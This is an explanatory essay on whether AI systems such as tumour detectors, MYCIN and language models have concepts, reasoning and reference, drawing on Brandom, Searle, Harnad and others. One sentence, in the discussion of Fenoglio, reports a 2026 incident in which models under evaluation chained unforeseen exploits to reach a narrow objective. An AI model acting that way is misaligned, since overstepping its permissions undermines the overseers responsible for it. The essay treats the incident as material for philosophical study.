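# Can AI systems have concepts and values, or do they only detect patterns?

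## The argument from the tumour detector

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether any of these systems has concepts, as a doctor has the concept of cancer. Broadly, a concept is an ability or inner state that lets a system group things as one kind and draw conclusions from that, though theories differ on what else is required. Someone who applies the concept "cancer" to a lump is also committed to claims about growth, treatment and risk. A set of concepts linked by such inferences is called a conceptual framework. The dispute extends to values, because a system without a concept of harm could hardly treat anything as harmful.

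One argument for the sceptical answer starts from a program that finds tumours in scans. Such a program is a detector, a system trained to output a label or probability for an input, such as "tumour, 0.93" for a scan. The argument circulates in several versions and has no single author. Its steps are these:

1. A network trained on labelled scans outputs, for each new scan, the probability of a tumour.
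2. It would output the same numbers if the labels in its training had been meaningless codes.
3. Knowing what cancer is takes more than that.
4. So the detector does not have the concept of cancer.
5. So AI systems that learn from statistical regularities, as the detector did, do not have concepts in general.

Steps 1 to 4 concern one kind of program, and few people would dispute them. Most of the disagreement is about step 5, which covers every system that learns from data, including the language models behind chatbots.

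A closely related published argument uses faces instead of tumours. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, observe that facial recognition software does not understand that faces are parts of bodies, or what expressions do in social life. They write that AI researchers generally agreed on such points until quite recently, when language models split the field. *AI Doesn't Know What It's Doing*, an opinion essay in First Things, goes further and concludes that both robots and chatbots work on patterns in data, with no knowledge of the abstract ideas involved.

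### How a detector learns

The network receives a scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. It multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, and the multipliers, called weights, determine the output, a single number between 0 and 1. Training repeats three steps many times. The network processes a scan that a person has already labelled, a formula calculates the error by comparing the output with the label, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

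A common formula for the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If a scan with a tumour gets 0.93, the error is −ln 0.93, or about 0.07. If a tumour-free scan gets 0.93, the correct label received only 0.07, so the error is −ln 0.07, or about 2.66. Confident mistakes produce the largest errors, so they change the weights most.

Gershgorn's *We trained an algorithm to detect cancer in just 2 hours* recounts how the news outlet Quartz went through this process with a radiologist and the co-founder of a medical AI company. They used nearly 200,000 CT images, some with malignant growths, some with benign ones and some with none. One network learned to find nodules and another to judge whether a nodule was malignant. After training, somebody still has to choose a threshold, the probability above which the program raises an alarm. A lower threshold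 catches more tumours but also sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests. Gershgorn explains the usual measure, recall, with an example. A program with 60% recall at one false alarm per scan catches 60% of tumours if its users accept one false alarm per scan.

None of this depends on the word "tumour". The label enters the formula as a 1 or a 0, and a programmer could make the screen display "class 1" without changing any weights. So the claim about meaningless codes is true of ordinary detectors.

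The example of the codes proves less than it seems to. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) discusses an image classifier that assigns a picture to "class 949". The training pictures for that class showed strawberries, and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. On some theories, this history makes the class about strawberries, whatever its name. English words are arbitrary signs too, and a medical student who learned all about tumours under a made-up name would know no less about them. The example shows only that the label gives the network nothing beyond a division of scans into two piles, whereas an English speaker who hears "tumour" can draw on everything else she knows about tumours.

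### Four parts of knowing what cancer is

The claim that knowing what cancer is takes "more than that" needs filling in. The following checklist is a working device for the present discussion, not a theory from the literature. It divides knowing what cancer is into four parts:

- **Recognition:** spotting cases.
- **Inference:** knowing the causes, course and effects of the disease, and so what follows from a diagnosis.
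- **Reference:** having a word or inner state that is about the disease itself, and not about something that merely goes with it.
- **Valuation:** treating the disease as bad for the patient in a way that guides choice. Being able to report that other people think it bad is not enough.

A radiologist has all four, and her recognition already draws on inference. *Premature Autopsy*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, explains that a radiologist with a CT scan of a pancreatic mass may need to compare it with an ultrasound from four months ago or an MRI from two years ago to judge how the mass has progressed. Doctors also use imaging to determine a tumour's stage, see whether treatment is working and watch for the cancer's return, as the National Cancer Institute notes. Someone who does not know how the disease develops could not make sense of any of these tasks.

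After learning that an AI program had read one of her mammograms, the journalist and AI researcher Meredith Broussard set out to run her own images through a detector. She expected to supply her medical records too and to get back a detailed analysis. *Computers don't diagnose the same way that doctors do* (Zaringhalam, 2024) reports that the program took a static image, drew a circle around one area and gave a score. On the first attempt, the program found nothing significant, and Broussard discovered that the resolution of her image was too low (Advisory Board, 2023). The file was also in full colour format, though it looked black and white to her, and the program required a single channel. A human reader would have seen that the image was a poor copy of a mammogram and asked for a better one.

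| | Radiologist | Patient | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Yes, with help from history and earlier images | Usually not from a scan | Yes, for images like those in its training |
| Inference | Yes, in detail | Yes, in outline | No |
| Reference | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Valuation | Yes | Yes | No; people choose the threshold |

Most patients cannot find a tumour on a scan, but we still say they know what cancer is. A tumour detector can find one but can do little else. Recognising tumours is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing what cancer is, which is good support for the claim that the detector lacks the concept of cancer. This holds even under the broad definition of a concept, because the detector groups scans but draws no further conclusion from the grouping.

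Reference is harder to judge. People who were looking at tumours produced the labels, which counts in favour of reference, but a detector may respond to a cue that merely accompanies the disease, a risk that Clinical Lab Products reports for AI tools in pathology. Valuation is clearer. A missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, and Broussard points out that developers must decide how much risk to tolerate. The threshold reflects their judgement, and the network would run just as well with one that missed half the tumours.

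### From one detector to every system that learns

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Many can also take images. Training follows the same cycle of output, error and adjustment of weights described earlier, but the task and the data are very different. Nobody has to label the examples, since the text itself contains the right answer, and the data include large parts of the web and collections of books. Mitchell and Krakauer put the size of these networks at billions to trillions of weights. While a detector learns from scans with one label each, a language model learns to predict how textbooks on oncology, patients' diaries, arguments over screening policy and obituaries continue. Information about how cancers spread improves its predictions of what comes after "the biopsy showed that the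 cancer had spread to the".

The final step of the argument, from the detector to all learning systems, assumes that the detector lacks the concept because it learned from statistical regularities. But the detector has other limits that would explain the lack equally well. It answers only one question, its data contain nothing about causes or treatment, and its only output is a number, so it could not state a conclusion even if it reached one. A language model has none of these limits. The detector's failure is therefore weak evidence about language models, though it does not follow that they have the concept.

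A defender of the argument can reply that more data and a wider task only produce more correlations of the same sort. Part of the original argument does apply to language models. Words, or pieces of words, reach a language model as code numbers, and if an engineer swapped the codes consistently throughout the training data, the model would learn exactly the same thing. The swap would preserve the pattern of relations among the codes, of which there are many thousands, where the detector had two. Whether relations among words could ever amount to a grasp of what the words are about is an old question. The best-known argument that they could not is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for symbols he cannot read.

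Mitchell and Krakauer set out both sides as they stood in early 2023. Sceptics held that training in word prediction teaches the form of language without its meaning. They argued that people know what a tickle is because they have bodies, while a model that uses the word has never felt one. Others held that a word's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is its relations to other words and thoughts, and that language models capture much of this. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that the models of that time lacked concepts, by which they meant internal mental models that include causal knowledge and support predictions, analogies and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. They left open whether later models might form such concepts, or might do equally well in some non-human way.

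More recent commentary has not settled the question. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa describes a language model that works out the order in which to balance a marble, a beach ball and a stove pot on grass, a question unlikely to be in its training data. He also argues that the apparent understanding of the world behind such answers often fails closer inspection. The abstract of a 2026 talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, describes the successes and failures of current models as unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, tests designed for children or for patients with brain injuries may mislead researchers who apply them to machines.

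### What would count as understanding

Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some is about what "understanding" requires. Chen and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and insist that a claim about understanding should specify both. "AI systems do not understand" specifies neither, since the system could be a whole class of networks, one trained network, or a network with internet access, and a system may understand one aspect of its subject but not another.

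They then distinguish two basic accounts of understanding. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a suitable representation of the target. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do, including how it handles new cases. Either account can include further requirements. One is that the inner state or ability must have come about through the right connection to the target, as with the strawberries. Another is that the system must have had the relevant experience, so someone who has never felt grief would not fully understand it.

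Two imaginary programs show why the choice matters. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of distances observed for a limited number of times. EQUATION computes the distance as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. EQUATION ignores air friction, so it can be less accurate than LOOK-UP for times in the table. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

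Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept both figures and still disagree. Dr Benchmark thinks the score is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence. She cares about what is inside the program, and only EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance. Running the same test again would not settle their dispute, because they disagree about what counts as understanding and what is only a sign of it.

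An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION, however, if it requires good performance to extend to new cases. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry to return. LOOK-UP might still meet a requirement about history. If its table came from measurements of real falls, it has a direct tie to real objects and real air, though it is doubtful that it understands gravity.

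The same distinction applies to hospital figures. A detector that outscored every radiologist on a set of scans would have shown excellent recognition, but its score would not measure the other three parts of the checklist. A system can also score highly by using cues in the test instead of the ability being tested. Mitchell and Krakauer describe an early language model, BERT, that came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers found that certain words in the answer options, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT did little better than random guessing.

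Looking inside a system also has problems. A representation is an inner state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it, much as a person might have Newton's law stored in the brain and still constantly misapply it. An intervention gives better evidence that the model uses the information, because it deliberately changes the internal activity to see whether the output changes as predicted.

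### What researchers have believed

Researchers in natural language processing were divided before ChatGPT appeared. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked them whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense" (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, and 67% agreed when asked about models that also have access to images or other kinds of data.

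These figures rest on 327 active researchers, about 5% of the group the survey was meant to represent. (Mitchell and Krakauer give 480, the number who completed the questionnaire.) Americans were over-represented and agreed far more often than Europeans, 61% against 31%, so the even split partly reflects who answered. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the definition they preferred. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure a model's understanding of language, so some respondents evidently believed that a model could learn to understand from text but that text-only tests could not measure that understanding.

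*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey, which collected complete answers from 303 researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. When asked what those systems lacked, 59% chose reasoning and 54% generalisation. Respondents were less sceptical about future systems built on similar technology, and those who named building intelligent systems as a research goal were more likely to call the existing ones intelligent. The 2022 question was whether some model could in principle understand, so the drop from 51% to 29% does not show a trend. Both surveys also predate the models of 2026.

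## Whether reasoning from facts requires concepts

Most respondents to the survey of late 2024 and early 2025 said that systems based on language models lack reasoning. This matters for concepts too, because one influential school of philosophy holds that to have a concept is to be able to reason with it. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars set out the idea in the 1950s, and Robert Brandom has since developed it into a full theory of language called inferentialism.

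### Responding to something and having a concept of it

A thermostat switches on the heating whenever a room is cold, and a trained parrot can squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, perhaps as reliably as a human observer. Brandom says that the thermostat and the parrot merely respond to things, while the observer classifies them under a concept. He thinks that appealing to "awareness" is easy but explains little about this difference, and he turns to Sellars for an account of it. A person who says "that's red" has ruled out "that's green", has given others a reason to think that the thing is coloured, and may have to answer "are you sure, in this light?" The parrot can do nothing further with its squawk. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom accordingly identifies the content of a concept with its role in reasoning.

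Many of the steps that make up such a role are not steps of formal logic. Sellars thought that a step like "it is a malignant tumour, so it may spread" was good as it stood, without the extra premise "all malignant tumours may spread" that formal logic requires. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, illustrate his point with the step from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit". Philosophers call these steps material inferences because they depend on the subject matter, whereas a formal inference holds for any subject.

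Gubelmann (2026), in *Putting reasons back into reasoning*, points out that some material inferences are certain and others are open to revision. If Berlin is south of Oslo, then Oslo must be north of Berlin. It is reasonable to conclude that a polar bear is more likely than a gorilla to survive an Arctic winter, but not after learning that the bear is terminally ill and the gorilla lives in a research station. Most medical inferences are also open to revision, so understanding "malignant" requires knowing both what follows from it and which further facts would cancel that conclusion.

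Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, and three of his terms recur in the debate about AI. A speaker who asserts something makes a **commitment**, taking on the claim's consequences and a duty to defend it. **Entitlement** is the right to make the claim, which a speaker can earn by giving good reasons. **Scorekeeping** is keeping track of each other's commitments and entitlements. Suppose a radiologist tells a surgeon that a tumour is malignant. The surgeon counts her as committed to the claim that it may spread, and asks about the biopsy. If the biopsy shows benign tissue, the radiologist loses her entitlement and has to withdraw the claim.

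Brandom's *Handout for Lecture 1 Reasoning and Representing* uses a definition of implication from the logicians Greg Restall and David Ripley. A set of claims implies another claim if it is "out of bounds" to accept the whole set and reject the other claim, meaning that nobody can be entitled to do both.

The tumour detector does none of this. It could output 0.93 for a scan and 0.10 for a slightly cropped copy of the same scan, and the program would not register a conflict. A hospital that has tested the program may be entitled to rely on the figure, but that entitlement belongs to the hospital. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue more generally in *The Testimony Gap* that the "assertions" of machines can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. When a radiologist signs a report that includes the detector's finding, she is the one who is committed to it.

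A language model is a harder case because it can list what follows from "malignant" and give some reasons when asked. Its input also includes the earlier conversation, so its previous claims affect its later output, which looks something like keeping score. Whether these are real moves in the game depends on what counts as a move, and the theory is somewhat unclear about that. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars explains meaning by rule-governed moves and transitions without making their nature clear.

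### MYCIN and the patient with cholera

Medical programs drew conclusions from facts long before language models existed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, discussed the best known of them, MYCIN, in his lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). MYCIN, developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked for the patient's name, sex and age, then for suspected organisms, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results, and recommended a course of antibiotics.

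MYCIN's programmers gave it a collection of rules, each with a pattern and an action, and it learned nothing from data. If the facts in the database matched the pattern, the program carried out the action. For example, a simplified rule might have MYCIN record antibiotic Y as suitable, with a given degree of confidence, if the organism is of type X and the infection is in the blood. Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts on bacterial diseases.

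According to McCarthy, MYCIN's rules covered microbes and the parts of the body they infect, the signs and laboratory findings that indicate them, and the drugs used against them. They did not cover doctors, hospitals, or the events of falling ill and dying. MYCIN recorded many facts about the current patient, but no variable in the program ranged over patients, so it could not compare one person's infection with another's.

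McCarthy illustrates the result with cholera. If a user entered that a patient had the cholera bacterium in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy says the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea too.

McCarthy used the case to show that MYCIN had no information about its own limits. The case also supports the broader point that sound inference from facts does not require understanding what the facts are about, at least not in the full sense in which a doctor understands it. MYCIN's inference from the bacterium to the drug was sound as far as it went, though nothing in the program represented a person who might live or die.

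An inferentialist can accept this and still argue that the example supports her view. A doctor's concept of cholera includes inferences that MYCIN lacked, from cholera to severe diarrhoea, from loss of fluid to death within days, and from there to giving fluids first. On this reading, MYCIN had part of the concept, and the rest consisted of more inferences of the same kind. The sceptic will answer that a program with a thousand more rules would only be a larger MYCIN, still passing from pattern to action without understanding why anything follows.

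### What the Tortoise said

Lewis Carroll's short dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows a limit to how much "seeing why" anyone can demand. Achilles has two premises from geometry: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). He concludes that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he should accept Z. Achilles answers that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks him to write that down as a further premise, C, accepts it, and still does not accept Z. Achilles now needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end.

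The usual lesson is that inference cannot consist only in holding premises. At some point the reasoner has to move from what she accepts to something new, and adding another premise does not remove the need for that step. This supports Sellars, because adding "all malignant tumours may spread" to the tumour inference still leaves a step to take. It also weakens the complaint about MYCIN. If seeing why a conclusion follows means holding one more belief, the Tortoise can ask about that belief too. A radiologist who has given her last reason simply goes on to the conclusion, as the program does.

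But Carroll's regress does not show that every transition between mental states is an inference. Gubelmann imagines someone who tastes a Mojito and remembers the blue of the sea at Miami Beach. Nobody would say that the drinker infers the colour from the taste. Something must separate reasoning from association and from blind rule-following, and there are three obvious candidates.

One requirement is generality. Someone who can think that this tumour is malignant and that mole is harmless should also be able to think that the mole is malignant. The detector fails this requirement because it can answer only one question. MYCIN did better because its rules applied to any patient with a listed infection, but it answered "unrecognized response" to any bacterium its programmers had not included. Language models accept almost any combination of ideas, though their performance can be uneven. Gubelmann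 cites a finding that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who her son was. Generality alone is not enough, since a pocket calculator can add any two numbers that fit on its display, yet few people think it reasons about them.

Correcting oneself when challenged is closer to what Brandom has in mind. MYCIN could explain its reasoning to the physician, who then decided whether to accept its advice. Because the program ran on explicit rules, the rules it displayed could be the ones that had produced the recommendation, but the physician's objections could not change them. A language model, by contrast, will revise a claim in response to almost any objection put in ordinary language, but the reasons it gives may have had no part in producing the claim. Readiness to revise also means little by itself, because a system that gives way to every objection is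 not distinguishing good ones from bad ones. A better test is whether the system withdraws a claim when shown a benign biopsy and keeps it when the user merely sounds annoyed.

"What if" questions test whether a system can reason from assumptions it does not hold to be true. What would the treatment be if the patient were allergic to penicillin? What would happen without treatment? MYCIN could handle some questions of the first kind, because one could run it again with a different allergy or test result, provided its rules mentioned them. It could not predict that an untreated patient would fall ill and die, because its vocabulary did not include illness or death. With the detector, one can only alter the image and get a new number, which measures how the program responds to images. A language model can produce answers to both questions, but whether they are right has to be tested.

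All three abilities come in degrees, and MYCIN, a rule-based program from the 1970s, had some of each. By these measures, the radiologist differs from MYCIN mainly in the range and flexibility of her inferences, and a language model falls somewhere between the two, or exceeds MYCIN in most respects. Philosophers who want a sharper boundary have to add a requirement. Recent writers on language models have proposed two, one about what causes a conclusion and one about the reasoner's standing among other reasoners.

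### Being moved by reasons

Gubelmann's requirement for inference is causal. To infer, in his sense, is to go from accepting one claim to accepting another because one takes the first to be a good reason for the second. A process can go from reasons to the conclusions they support without that support being what causes it to do so.

Gubelmann imagines a set of 400,000 sentence pairs in which a contradiction occurs exactly when the first sentence contains a negation and the second does not. A network could learn to label every such pair "contradiction" without checking whether the sentences conflict. On that data, it would be just as reliable as a person who understood contradiction, but Gubelmann calls its performance guessing. He argues that reliability cannot settle whether a system reasons, which is the parrot argument applied to sentences instead of colours.

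He extends this verdict to current language models. So-called reasoning models generate a long passage of intermediate text before their answer, but they still produce each word by predicting what is likely to come next, and in his view the reasons given in that text do not cause the conclusions. He concludes that purely neural systems are "likely" unable to reason, even in principle, and that purely symbolic systems like MYCIN fail because people cannot write down everything they know about the meanings of words. He has much higher hopes for systems that combine the two.

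In one such combination, a language model receives a pair of claims, such as that a woman is playing the violin and that a woman is playing an instrument, and proposes the missing link, "a violin is an instrument". The model translates the claims and the link into a formal language, and the theorem prover Isabelle checks whether the conclusion now strictly follows. If it does not, the model receives the prover's feedback and tries again. Gubelmann reports that this method translated sentences into formal language with 73% to 95% precision on key tests.

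A good reply to the negative half of his case is that "it predicts the next word" describes the task and the output, but not what determines the prediction. A network might predict "so it may spread" from a superficial cue or from something that tracks the relation between malignancy and spreading. Only the first would be guessing, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out which it is. His evidence of failure also comes from particular systems, none later than 2025, and he grants that it can be disputed.

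The positive half of Gubelmann's argument also creates a difficulty for him. Isabelle applies rules to formulas without any concept of a violin, just as MYCIN had no concept of a patient. If Isabelle's checking is enough to make the combined system respond to reasons, then responding to reasons only requires having the right causes in the right places, which does not rule out a neural network that has them. If Gubelmann insists that the system must also *take* the premise to be a good reason, he must explain "taking" without adding another premise and restarting the Tortoise's regress.

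Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, would rather drop the word "reasoning" for language models and speak of "inference". He means inference in the statistical sense, in which it is roughly equivalent to prediction. His starting point is that a language model is a function, written κ, that assigns to each text x a probability for every possible next word. Logicians' notions then become measurable properties of κ. If two texts x and x′ say the same thing in different words, the probabilities κ(·|x) and κ(·|x′) should hardly differ. And if y follows from x by a logical rule, the model should satisfy

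κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

for some small δ. Suppose a model has to answer yes or no to "may this malignant tumour spread?" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 in one wording and 0.80 in another. The distance between the two distributions is 0.15, where a perfectly stable system would show 0. Training rewards the model for matching its data and does not enforce either property, so Højer concludes that apparent logic in the output reflects regularities in the data.

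The measures are useful whatever we call the thing they measure, but the argument for changing its name is weaker. A program that applied a rule of logic perfectly would also be a function from texts to probabilities, with δ equal to zero, so the mathematical description fits both systems that follow logic and systems that do not. Imperfect stability does not disqualify a reasoner either. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, from whom Højer takes the demand for stable answers, showed that people often change their choices when the same options are worded differently.

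Replacing "reasoning" with "inference" can also cause confusion. AI engineers already say they "run inference" whenever they use a trained model, and Gubelmann objects that this has little to do with accepting one claim because another supports it. Adding "not" to a premise may reverse what follows from it while barely changing the probabilities of the next word. Philosophers use "inference" for the thing in dispute, so it seems a poor choice if the aim is to stop people from reading too much into "reasoning".

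### Having a standing among reasoners

The other requirement concerns interaction between participants. Arai and Tsugawa think language models fit inferentialism fairly well. On their account, models learn to infer "fruit" from "apple" through countless texts in which people make that inference, which is how Sellars thought material inference worked. Nobody programs logical rules into the models, and any formal logic they display is a later by-product.

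Arai and Tsugawa also find a place for norms, in the training that uses human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. From these choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, that gives every answer a score r. Its error for one comparison is

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The error is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points less, in which case training pushes to reverse their order. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, while a penalty limits how far its behaviour moves from what it was before. Arai and Tsugawa hold that a low rating works as a sanction, much as disapproval does among speakers, and that correctness arises in the exchange between people and models.

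The main objection comes from Brandom's own theory, which distinguishes what speakers do from what they ought to do. Feedback changes what a model is disposed to output, and if the raters had preferred false answers, the same procedure would have produced a model that gave them. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge this dependence, but suggest that a norm may bind participants in a practice even if it looks like a mere disposition from outside. Their reply is fair up to a point, since children also learn to speak partly through approval and correction. But children later become able to dispute the corrections, and it remains to be shown that a model does anything equivalent. Arai and Tsugawa also leave open whether models use concepts in Brandom's full sense, and they note that his theory, which deals in whole propositions, fits awkwardly with networks that compute with continuous quantities.

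Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same philosopher. When a person talks with a language model, he argues, the person does all the scorekeeping. People decide whether an output is correct and bear the consequences of acting on it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. A model's statement can be false without being the model's mistake, because the model never committed itself to anything. Fenoglio applies this even to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models under evaluation chained together unforeseen exploits to reach a narrow objective. People had set the objective and the permissions, and human institutions had to answer for the breach.

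More capable models would not change Fenoglio's verdict. He holds that undertaking a commitment means being in a position where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the loss when they withdraw your entitlement. He says no behaviour could prove that a system is in such a position.

That makes the thesis hard to refute, but it also limits what we can learn from it about concepts. Someone can lack standing and still be able to reason, as when a witness whom no court will hear works out who committed the crime. Fenoglio could answer that the witness learned to reason among people who held her to account, whereas a model has only the written record of such exchanges and the ratings of its trainers. This is a real difference, but it is one of history and social position, and it doesn't settle whether the model can tell a good reason from a bad one. Brandom's *Artificial Intelligence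 and Analytic Pragmatism* states the central claim of AI in terms of ability, saying that a computer could in principle *do* what is needed to say something.

*Should Care Robots Answer?* (2026) describes the programmed and learned decision structures that care robots act on as "functional equivalents of reasons". These structures distinguish between alternatives, and people can inspect them as explanations, but the paper grants that they involve no reflective judgement of the human kind. On this view, a language model could have the inferential part of a concept without being answerable for anything it outputs.

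Fenoglio does not rule out that future institutions could give artificial systems a position of the required sort. A hospital could already suspend a model after bad advice and restore it after a successful review. The suspension would be a sanction in his sense only if the model, and not just its developer, bore the loss.

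## Whether words must be connected to the world

Giving reasons, revising claims and answering "what if" questions all connect words to other words. But a radiologist who says "cancer" is also talking about a disease that existed before anyone had a word for it. The connection between her word and the disease is the reference part of the checklist, and grounding is whatever produces that connection. If a language model's words have no such connection, even its sound inferences using the word "cancer" may be about the disease only for the people who read them.

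### Three arguments from isolation

In his Chinese room argument of 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in his own language. People outside pass him slips of Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe as a reply, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man does not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same program would understand no more than the man does, because it too would only be handling symbols by their shape.

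According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the room, and the whole room, including its rules and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still would not understand Chinese. Supporters of the robot reply accept that the room understands nothing, and propose giving the program a robot body with cameras and arms, which would connect its symbols to things. Searle answered that the cameras' signals would reach the man as more symbols he cannot read.

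Both answers depend on the premise that handling symbols by their shape can never amount to understanding, whatever the symbols are connected to. The example makes this premise easy to picture because the man can tell us that he understands nothing, but his report is good evidence only about himself. Defenders of the systems reply never claimed that he would understand, and they can say that when he memorises the book, he comes to contain a second system that is still distinct from him. The thought experiment shows that the two sides disagree about the premise, but it gives little independent reason to accept it.

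In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad drew on Searle but asked a narrower question, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Searle was concerned with understanding, which he left unexplained. Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could have meaning of their own, and not just for the people who interpret them, whether or not the machine understands. He called this the symbol grounding problem. It is like trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads to other entries, and the learner never reaches a thing that a word stands for.

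The dictionary argument assumes that symbols without meaning cannot give one another meaning, so at least some of them must connect to their objects without relying on other symbols. Harnad thought this was possible and proposed tying symbols to two kinds of sensory representation, one that preserves the shapes objects project onto the senses and one that picks out the features shared by all members of a category. He thought neural networks were well suited to supplying both. On his proposal, a tumour detector might be part of the solution because, unlike a medical dictionary, it has a link to images.

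Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands talk by telegraph. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never seen a coconut above water and does not know that the signals have anything to do with coconuts.

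Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail to answer convincingly when asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider that prediction doubtful, because language models often answer such questions plausibly. But even if the octopus answered them all well, nothing it had learned about the signal "coconut" would help it tell a coconut from a stone placed in front of it. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate, and they hold that this relation cannot be learned from form alone. Better performance in conversation does not refute either claim, so critics have to argue that meaning is something else or that a model's input is more than form.

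### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. People understand "justice" and "wit" without any object to point at. They also understand "aphid-sized accordion", though none exists, and "perpetual motion machine", though none could exist. The paper's most developed example is the postage stamp. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Most people who know the word have never considered most of these cases, so knowing the word can't be a matter of knowing everything it refers to. Instead, they know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

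On this account, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" depends on its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and it changes when their meanings change. For example, once credit cards became a way of paying, people could see that stamps could be bought with them too. The theory resembles Brandom's inferentialism, but it concerns relations among a thinker's inner states and does not require commitment or standing.

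Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model could learn these relations from text because people's concepts shape what they write. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, since gravity produced those movements. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a result that mathematicians can sometimes use a record of a single measurement over time to reconstruct the overall shape of a system that varies in many dimensions. Text might likewise be a partial record of something much richer. Whether a particular model has learned the relations is an empirical question. The two argue that neither its training data nor the fact that it predicts words can settle it, because only the model's inner states show how its representations relate to one another.

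The postage stamp example shows that nobody has a complete list of a word's referents in mind, but the word could still refer to things, and Piantadosi and Hill do not claim otherwise. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, relevant to some words and not to others. Reference is hard to treat as optional for "cancer", because two words can play the same role and still be about different things.

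The philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrated this with a planet called Twin Earth, which is like ours in every visible way except that the liquid in its rivers and seas is a substance called XYZ, not H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both drew the same conclusions from "water", but our word referred to H₂O and theirs to XYZ. Similarly, suppose that long before the microscope, doctors in two isolated countries used the same word for a wasting illness that had the same symptoms and course in both countries but a different cause in each. Their concepts would play the same role, yet each group would be talking about the disease in its own country.

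Coelho Mollo and Millière make the point more generally. Indefinitely many networks of concepts are consistent, so something must explain why ours fits the world we live in. Unless the fit is a miracle, they argue, at least part of the network must be connected to the world more directly. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even inferentialism needs links from perception to language, such as from seeing a cat to "this is a cat", and from language to the actions it prompts. A text-only model could therefore capture much of the inferential role of "cancer" while it remains an open question whether the model's word refers to the disease.

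### Borrowing reference from other speakers

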